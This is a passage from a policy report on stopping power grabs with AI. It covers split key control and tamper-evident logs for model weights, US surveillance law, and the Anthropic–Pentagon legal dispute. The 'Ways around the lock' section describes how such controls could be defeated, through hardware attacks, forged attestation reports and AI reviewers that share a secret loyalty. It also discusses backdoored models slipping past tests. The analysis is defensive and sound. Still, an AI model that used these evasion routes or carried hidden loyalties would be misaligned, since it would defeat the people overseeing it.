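Key-holders also need to know what happened after they gave consent. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits Monday's entry, its fingerprint changes, so Tuesday's entry no longer matches, and neither does anything after it. The company could hide the edit by rewriting the whole log, unless it had already sent each day's latest fingerprint to outsiders. The outsiders can detect a change without reading the log, which protects trade secrets.

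Fingerprints could also make it harder to replace an audited model with a secretly loyal one. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of the weights right after training, storing it in several safe places and checking regularly that the weights still match it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all the text that passes through its models internally, which had caught one harmless glitch.

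Anthropic plans to have internal logs of AI development by January 2027, but the roadmap does not say that outsiders will hold copies or fingerprints of them. Anthropic has also promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, who would be obvious people to hold these copies or fingerprints.

Logs show only the uses that were recorded. Secure hardware could help, because the key-holders could refuse to approve any program that doesn't record every use. But developers are also starting to use this hardware to keep customers' requests secret. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product designed to stop everyone involved in running a model, including Cohere, from reading a customer's requests. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch similar services by mid-2027, and says that even a subpoena couldn't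 make the provider reveal the requests.

This would protect a dissident from a government, but it would also protect an official using a model to plan a coup. One compromise would be to log the requests of powerful users in encrypted form and require three of five reviewers to agree before anyone could read them.

### Which actions suit a vote

Splitting control works best for actions that are rare, easy to recognise and hard to reverse.

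| Action | How well splitting suits it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Very well, because it should be rare and a stolen copy can't be recalled | Several parties, some outside the company, must agree each time |
| Starting a large training run | Well, because companies plan these runs far ahead | Several parties approve the code, data and purpose, and any major change |
| Creating an unrestricted version | Fairly well, though it can look like ordinary research | Several parties approve the version, its users and its deletion date |
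| Everyday queries | Badly, because there are far too many | Agree on rules in advance, then log the queries and review some of them |

Suppose a company's staff and agents send its models a million queries a day, and three reviewers spend ten seconds each on every query. This would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or over 1,000 people working full time. The reviewers would probably soon approve everything without reading it.

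Unrestricted versions of a model are hard to control because researchers often retrain models in small ways, and Forethought warns that any such retraining could remove a model's safeguards. Voting on every small experiment would halt research, so Forethought suggests requiring more sign-offs for projects that use more computing power, since these are more likely to produce a powerful unrestricted model or a model with a well-hidden loyalty. It also suggests training models to refuse research that could be used for good or harm until several people have approved it.

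### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known rule of this kind applies to nuclear weapons. In the United States, nobody may be alone with one, and a missile crew needs at least two officers to launch. The rule stops an officer from acting alone, but it does not bind the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent. Two-party control inside a company has a similar gap if both people answer to the same chief executive.

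The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on any number of suitable machines and give it to others, whereas a stolen warhead is only one weapon. A launch is a single event that every officer recognises, but a training run that inserts a secret loyalty may look like any other. Nuclear weapons deter without being used, so strict controls on them cause little disruption in normal times, while a company's models are useful only if people can work with them every day.

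### Several suppliers

Governments can't vote on every decision their AI systems make, so Forethought recommends that they buy critical systems, especially military ones, from several independent suppliers. A secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would then affect only some of the government's systems. The suppliers would also have to use models from different developers, because robots from four makers could all have the same secret loyalty if they relied on one company's AI.

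Adding suppliers does not always reduce the risk of a coup, though. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of delivering secretly loyal systems. With four suppliers, the chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent, and the chance that at least three do is only 0.05 per cent. Four suppliers are therefore much safer than one if a coup would need most of the systems, but more dangerous if a quarter would be enough.

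A quarter is well above the 10 per cent that Davidson told AXRP might be enough, so the other systems would have to resist, or at least warn people quickly. Forethought suggests having systems from different developers monitor each other, and giving autonomous weapons an off switch that does not depend on the AI. But a system prepared to resist other AI systems in a constitutional crisis could also resist the wrong side.

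All this is still a proposal. The Pentagon uses AI from several developers, but this does not by itself mean that one developer's model checks another's.

### Ways around the lock

The people who write the code are in the best position to defeat these measures. Secure hardware can prove which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so the key-holders need someone who understands the code, and didn't write it, to check it. Forethought recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review all the code. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some sensitive changes and uses Claude to help review routine ones. As AI writes more of the code, the reviewers may be copies of the model that wrote it. If those copies share a secret loyalty, they should count as a single key-holder.

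Whoever controls the data centre can physically attack the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about how a model was trained and run, excludes physical attacks such as tapping the connections to a machine's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one maker's secure hardware, cites two 2026 papers on breaking such protections with devices placed between the processor and its memory. Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted, from an older AMD chip, the secret on which its signed reports depend. With that secret, an attacker could forge the report in step 3 and trick honest key-holders into releasing their shares.

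Anthropic has long run its models on other companies' machines. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that corporate spies at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could probably steal the weights those companies host, though Anthropic's deputy security chief replied to the post. Anthropic is now building its own data centres, and in October it added their physical security to its goals. Owning the buildings keeps out the cloud companies' staff, but it leaves Anthropic in sole control of the hardware, with no independent company able to notice misuse or refuse to support it.

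A government could put pressure on all the key-holders at once. In June 2026, the month of the export-control directive against Anthropic, the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model (Fortune, 2026). Five key-holders in five American companies would all be subject to the same government. If no more than two of the five lived in any one country, no government could get three approvals by ordering its own residents to give them. Nor could it block a use by ordering them to refuse, because the other three could still approve it. However, the United States is unlikely to let foreigners hold a majority of the keys to its best models. It could also seize the machines, or have another model trained outside the scheme.

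Delay is the hardest problem in an emergency. If each of five holders has an 80 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, fewer than three will answer in time in about 6 per cent of emergencies. In Emil Michael's scenario, the military has two minutes to stop a hypersonic missile, which is too little time for a vote. The holders would have to approve that kind of use in advance, within limits that the hardware could enforce.

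For unforeseen emergencies, one person could have an override that immediately alerts every other holder and expires within hours. But a plotter could falsely declare an emergency, and those hours might be all they need.

It makes sense to require fewer people to stop something than to start it. One holder might be able to pause a training run, for instance, while three would have to agree to resume it. A mistaken pause would waste some of the company's time and money. The same rule would be much riskier for a military system, because one corrupt or frightened holder could switch off a country's defences during an attack.

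## Can statutes limit government use of AI for surveillance and policing?

Shared keys and secure hardware cannot restrain a government that chooses not to use them. In the United States, only the Constitution or a statute could require the government to accept limits. Both already restrict government surveillance and policing, but judges and legislators wrote most of these rules when watching one person took up another person's time.

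### What the law protects now

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so police investigating a crime usually need a warrant from a judge to conduct a search. Under a doctrine from the 1970s, people lost this protection for records they had shared with a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been. Following a suspect for a long time had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and the Court did not want new technology to remove the privacy that this difficulty had protected.

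In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had required Google to identify phones that were within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. They had a warrant, but the government argued they had not needed one. The Court held that obtaining even a short period of location data is a search. Its opinion also shows how quickly a cheap technique can spread. Google received its first such demand in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

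Both cases are about how police obtain data. They give much less guidance on what a government may do with data it already has, which is where AI makes the most difference.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers surveillance for intelligence purposes. Under its section 702, agencies can make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect what Americans say to these targets, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. In February 2025 a federal court ruled in *Hasbajrami* that such searches require a warrant. No court had reached this conclusion before, and the case is on appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

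Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), orders issued before the lapse stay in force until they expire, and the intelligence court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Once those orders expire, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target unless Congress renews the law. However, shortly before the lapse, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Letting a surveillance law expire may therefore restrain the executive less than it seems to.

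The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share records about citizens and permanent residents, and generally stops agencies from recording how people use their First Amendment rights. But it has broad exceptions for law enforcement, and most of its protections apply only to records that an agency looks up by name or another identifier. If an official asks an AI system to find everyone who went to a protest and criticised the police online, government lawyers could argue that the Act doesn't cover the search because it starts from a description instead of an identifier.

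The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which largely leaves the president to decide when disorder justifies sending troops. Other statutes let the military share information and equipment with the police. It would therefore probably be legal for a military AI system to identify suspects for civilian officers to arrest.

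### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Agencies can also avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. Many phone apps contain code from data brokers that reports the phone's location. Others send the location to advertisers during the automated auctions that decide which advert to show, and bidders can keep the data even if they lose. Brokers then combine and sell these records. Resch reports in *Surveillance for Sale* that the broker Venntel advertised billions of location signals a day from hundreds of millions of devices.

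The legal argument for buying the data is that a voluntary sale differs from a demand. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* quotes a law review article's statement that "the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open market transactions." Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most government bodies that had considered the question thought buying data was a valid way around the Constitution's restrictions, although some disagreed.

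*Chatrie* makes this position harder to defend. The Court said that people do not give up their privacy just by using ordinary phone services, and it's hard to see why a payment to the company should change that. But Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, doubt that courts will settle the matter soon. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for instance, argues that the data it buys identifies phones by advertising codes instead of phone numbers, though investigators can often still work out whose phone it is.

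### What happens when analysis needs no analysts

Until recently, an agency that bought everyone's data could not have read most of it. If analysts spent one hour on each of 330 million people, the work would take 165,000 working years, at 2,000 hours per year. At $100,000 per analyst per year, it would cost $16.5 billion.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the cost of answering one question on a PhD-level science test at about four hundredths of a cent. At that price, a thousand short queries about each person would cost:

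330,000,000 × 1,000 × $0.0004 = $132 million

This is only an illustration. A query that included a month of someone's messages would cost more than a test question, and the total leaves out the price of the data and of acting on the results. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than a tenth of the analysts' pay. The cost is also likely to fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about three to 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the measure.

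Such a system would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag about 330,000 innocent people. This would be a serious problem for a police force trying to find a few hundred terrorists, but a much smaller one for a government that mainly wanted to frighten its opponents.

### What agencies already do

No public evidence shows that a US agency runs a system like this on the whole population, but official records show agencies using AI for parts of the work. Most civilian agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, though the requirement does not cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), law enforcement was the most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

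ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes it as a way to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records that are hard to read. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* cites a user guide, obtained by the news site 404 Media, which shows that ELITE also puts potential deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is. Some of the data comes from the health department, so information collected for another purpose can help officers choose which neighbourhoods to raid.

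Immigration agents also carry Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* describes the app as a way to confirm identities in the field. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents had used the underlying database while detaining both American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants. 404 Media has documented at least one misidentification by the app.

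The American Civil Liberties Union sued DHS for documents and published the spreadsheets it obtained, which contained hundreds of thousands of location points that the border agency had bought from Venntel. The union said these were a small fraction of what the agency could get. Less is known about intelligence work. The privacy group EPIC (2026) warns that the government wants to run AI on section 702 data and data from brokers, and says a recent ruling by the intelligence court found significant compliance problems.

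### Rules that a president can cancel

Some of the most specific limits on government AI are executive policy, which a president can change without Congress. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to manage the risks of AI that affects people's rights. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with a memorandum that requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

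The agency that wants to use a tool also helps decide whether the safeguards apply. DHS rated Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but it listed ELITE as presumed high-impact and then "determined not high-impact". FedScoop found that the department seemed to use this exemption heavily. In a later update, DHS deleted all the risk management information for another high-impact use, apparently a tool that captures licence plates. FedScoop reported that the deleted fields had only ever read "in-progress".

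National security agencies had their own framework, which President Biden issued with a memorandum in October 2024. It banned some uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required extra checks on other uses. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little protection where no law restricts the surveillance. The memorandum makes agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and orders a new governance policy within 90 days, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

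EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework's list of banned uses. The old framework would not have done much to stop a determined president, who could revoke it with one signature. But while it was in force, officials who received an improper order could at least point to a written rule.

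### What Congress and the states have proposed

A statute is harder to remove. Sobel's *End-Running Warrants* describes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from obtaining location data, messages and other sensitive information "in exchange for anything of value". The House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act would also require warrants for such data, but Congress left the bill's reforms out of this spring's short extensions of section 702.

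Unlike those two bills, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) is mainly about AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced it in March, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply wherever the data came from, even if the department bought it. It should also cover the NSA, which is part of the department, but it would not cover the FBI, DHS or local police.

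The bill also bans using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. An agency could get around this ban by naming a second purpose, such as protecting a building near a protest, although it would still need a legal basis for tracking each person. The defence secretary can waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not its limits on surveillance. The bill doesn't specify who would investigate a breach, and it sets no penalty.

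Slotkin hoped to pass these limits in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that she expected the Senate committee to include her bill in its base text, and that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a similar bill to stop the department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. On 10 June the committee approved rules on military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that they emphasise human judgement while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes provisions on weapons, procurement and incident reporting in the House and Senate drafts, but none on surveillance.

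Senator Slotkin voted against the Armed Services Committee's bill. Her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) says that Republicans had defeated, on a party-line vote, an attempt to stop the military from being sent to polling places or used to seize ballots.

Supporters of section 702 may now use the same defence bill to bring it back. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in November that they wanted to attach the renewal before a new Democratic majority took office, as that majority would probably demand reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, are among those pushing for a quick renewal. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

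Some states have gone further. In 2025, Montana became the first to restrict government purchases of personal data, and Washington State has limited facial recognition since 2021. These laws bind state and local agencies, but a state generally can't regulate how federal agents do their work.

| Measure | What it bans | Main exceptions | Who would enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Agencies buying location data, messages and other sensitive data | Data obtained through a warrant or other legal process | Courts, by excluding evidence | Not law |
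| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Buying Americans' sensitive data, or searching section 702 data for them, without a warrant | Emergencies and consent | Mainly courts | Not law |
| AI Guardrails Act | Defense Department use of AI to track people in the US without an individual legal basis | None for surveillance | Nobody named | Sent to committee in March 2026 |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Some uses of autonomous weapons without human judgement | Unclear whether existing waivers would survive | The Pentagon, with oversight by Congress | In negotiation with the House in November |
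| Montana's data law | State and local agencies buying sensitive electronic data | Warrants, some subpoenas, consent | State courts | In force |
| Washington's facial recognition law | Continuous tracking or live identification by state and local agencies | Warrants, emergencies, some missing-person searches | State courts | In force |

### What Europe bans, and what it leaves out

The European Union already limits police use of AI by law. Its AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed its own law allowing it. They must notify two regulators, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency police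 can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

If the European rules applied to federal agents in the United States, Mobile Fortify would probably need much closer supervision, though scanning one person's face during a stop differs from scanning a crowd. The European rules also have a clear advantage over *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* because they restrict how police use data as well as how they get it.

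But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. An intelligence service could therefore run the population-wide search in the calculation above without breaking the Act, though it would still have to respect national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. If it passed the system to the police for use against ordinary crime, the Act would apply.

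Hungary tested the police rules in March 2025, when its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. Critics said this violated the AI Act, although it was debatable whether the system worked fast enough to count as "live". The law was still in force when the march took place in June. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, but each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities.

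### The case for flexibility

Intelligence officials argue that strict limits would lead to deaths. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. Investigators often search a database because they don't yet have the evidence a warrant requires. NSPM-11 adds that earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI while rivals deployed it with little regard for civil liberties. In the accompanying *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises to speed up adoption while keeping clear lines of accountability.

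*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also disputes that searching the section 702 collection is a separate search under the Constitution. It compares this to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, which already has them lawfully, and notes that the intelligence court has sided with the government four times. One weakness of the comparison is that people send their tax returns to the government for officials to read, but they don't send it their emails to friends abroad.

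Supporters can also point out that internal rules sometimes work. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee say a 2024 law made more than 50 reforms, some meant to fix what they call the FBI's poor record of compliance. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

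AI could also make the count of searches less meaningful. An official who types 7,000 names makes 7,000 searches, but an AI system may read millions of messages to answer a single question, such as which Americans in the collection seem sympathetic to a foreign cause. A warrant rule for searches that use an American's name might not cover that question, so a new statute would need to define a search by whose messages the system reads.

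A statute could reasonably make exceptions for emergencies and let agencies use AI to translate documents or sort evidence they obtained with a warrant, without allowing them to analyse everyone. In an emergency, it could allow a fast search about a specific threat and require a court to approve the search afterwards, as the European rules do for facial recognition.

### Who would enforce the limits?

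People usually never find out that an agency has searched their data, which makes the search hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups. They could not prove that the government was about to intercept their communications, so they had no standing (the right to bring the case). Laperruque and Ringrose see the same obstacle to challenging data purchases, because agencies keep the purchases secret.

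Criminal defendants can sometimes challenge surveillance successfully where others can't, but it takes a long time and winning may not help them. Agron Hasbajrami was arrested in 2011 and learned only after pleading guilty that prosecutors had used section 702 evidence. In the 2025 ruling, the court held that the FBI had needed a warrant, but let the evidence stand because agents had acted in good faith. Chatrie's case began with a robbery in 2019, and the trial court admitted the location data for the same reason. Nobody can bring such a challenge if the government uses surveillance to intimidate people and never prosecutes them.

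The Posse Comitatus Act is easier to enforce when the military uses soldiers than when it uses AI, because people can see soldiers. California sued after President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the deployment had broken the Act, though the government appealed. A state has no comparable way to notice that the military is using AI to choose whom federal agents will visit.

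Independent reviewers could inspect the government's use of AI on the public's behalf, but the president may be able to remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without enough members to start new investigations. Congressional committees can demand records and cut budgets, but they need to know what to ask for, and the majority may belong to the president's party.

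Officials inside the agencies may therefore be the most important check, and AI could replace many of them. As in a company, fewer participants would mean fewer possible whistleblowers. A programme with 165,000 analysts would be almost impossible to hide, but one run by only 20 people, with AI doing the reading, might stay secret for years.

A statute could replace some of those witnesses with records by requiring every AI analysis of Americans' data to leave a log that the agency cannot alter. The log would show who ordered the analysis, whose data the system read and what legal basis the official gave. Staff who work for the courts or Congress could inspect the logs, and the people affected could receive notice once secrecy was no longer necessary. Congress could also set a fixed sum in damages, so that people could win a lawsuit without proving a financial loss. The inspectors would probably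 need AI to read so many logs, and they should not have to rely on a system chosen by the agency they are inspecting.

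## Can a government compel or take over an AI developer?

Limits on how agencies use AI would be much less effective if the president could order a developer to build whatever an agency wanted. No single American statute gives the president that power, but several older laws cover parts of it. Congress wrote most of them with factories, shipments and foreign enemies in mind. These laws make it easier for the government to stop a company from doing something than to make it do something new.

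### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to close America's steel mills, and President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize them. Truman relied on the general powers of the presidency instead of a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that those powers did not allow the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize industries during labour disputes.

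Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the act. The president's power is then at its strongest.
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. The result depends on the circumstances.
3. Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its weakest.

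Truman's seizure fell into the third category. Whether a president can give an AI company a particular order therefore depends mostly on which laws Congress has passed.

### What the Defense Production Act covers

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the US government three relevant powers. The president can require companies to fill defence orders before other orders, and a company able to fill a defence order must normally accept it. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving some of the country's AI chips for military work. The third power is to demand information from companies. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

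A president could use allocation to steer computing power towards a favoured company, which could concentrate power even if no developer were ordered to change its model. But the Act lets the president control how the civilian market distributes a material only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that there is no other reasonable way to meet defence needs.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so any order issued since then has depended on a later extension. Press reports in November 2026 still described the Act as available to the president, but a company that received an order would be wise to check the date of the latest extension first.

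### Could a priority order change a model?

Whether a government can compel or take over an AI developer probably depends on which of a model's protections it wants to remove. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the safeguards could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see, and the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract.

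Dropping the usage policy would be the easiest change for the government to order. The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to accept a contract, but the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its two limits had always been part of its terms for the Pentagon. The government would probably reply that the phrase covers terms like price and delivery. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI model.

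Retraining is harder for the government to compel. The same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained to help with mass surveillance would arguably be a new product. However, Anthropic already made special models for the government, so officials could say that adapting Claude was a service it sold. Another exception covers items that a company makes only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years, so a developer that kept its strongest model internal might have a stronger case for refusing than one that sold it. But the Commerce Department wrote these exceptions and could narrow them.

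A company could also challenge an order on constitutional grounds. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the limit on passcode attempts on a dead gunman's iPhone, so that the FBI could get into it. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, because courts had treated computer code as speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided the question. Forcing a developer to retrain a model to express different judgements seems at least as close to compelled speech as forcing Apple to write that software.

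The government also can't use a priority order under the Defense Production Act to stop researchers from resigning, because the Act excludes contracts of employment. This practical obstacle will weaken as AI systems do more of the research and the work depends less on people who can resign.

### Emergency economic powers and seizure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it much more easily to cut off a Chinese customer than to change what an American company sells to Americans. The Act also exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. The Supreme Court's February decision on tariffs is a further reason to expect judges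 to read the Act narrowly.

Taking over a company would be harder still. The original DPA let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies under the DPA therefore relies on a power the act no longer contains. An older defence statute, the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It refers to "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether that includes a model running in a data centre. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay for whatever it took.

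| Order to an AI company | Most likely legal basis | Probable *Youngstown* category |
|---|---|---|
| Supply an existing model to the military first | DPA priority order | First |
| Report on unreleased models | DPA information demand | First |
| Drop limits on how the military uses a model | DPA priority order | Disputed |
| Retrain a model to remove its refusals | DPA priority order | Disputed, and weaker |
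| Cut off foreign users | Export controls | First, if the rules cover remote use |
| Transfer ownership to the state | None in force | Third |

### The Pentagon's two threats

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage limits for a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were already in place when the Pentagon's security agency cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

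At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

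Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

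Afterwards, Emil Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had used two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military systems. Anthropic went to court in California to challenge that designation and the wider bans. Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and must be filed within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

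### Why Anthropic won in California

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures while the case continued. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means, and by September it had moved most of its classified AI work elsewhere. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The government argued that a contract dispute isn't speech, and that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. In response, Lin relied mainly on the government's own documents. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids.

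The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before the measures took effect, which mattered because the memorandum got an important fact wrong. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asked it. Any new version had to pass the Pentagon's tests before deployment. OpenAI, which runs its own filters on the models it supplies, may have more technical ability to interfere than Anthropic had.

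In court the government dropped this claim and argued that any new model might contain hidden changes that tests would miss. Research on secret loyalties supports that worry more than Lin's ruling suggests. But that worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust in the company.

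Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on its terms. The statute also required Hegseth to explain which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost a separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's own authority.

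### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a dissatisfied Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

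The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 Act refers to the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, neither required a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for limiting Claude's use didn't matter.

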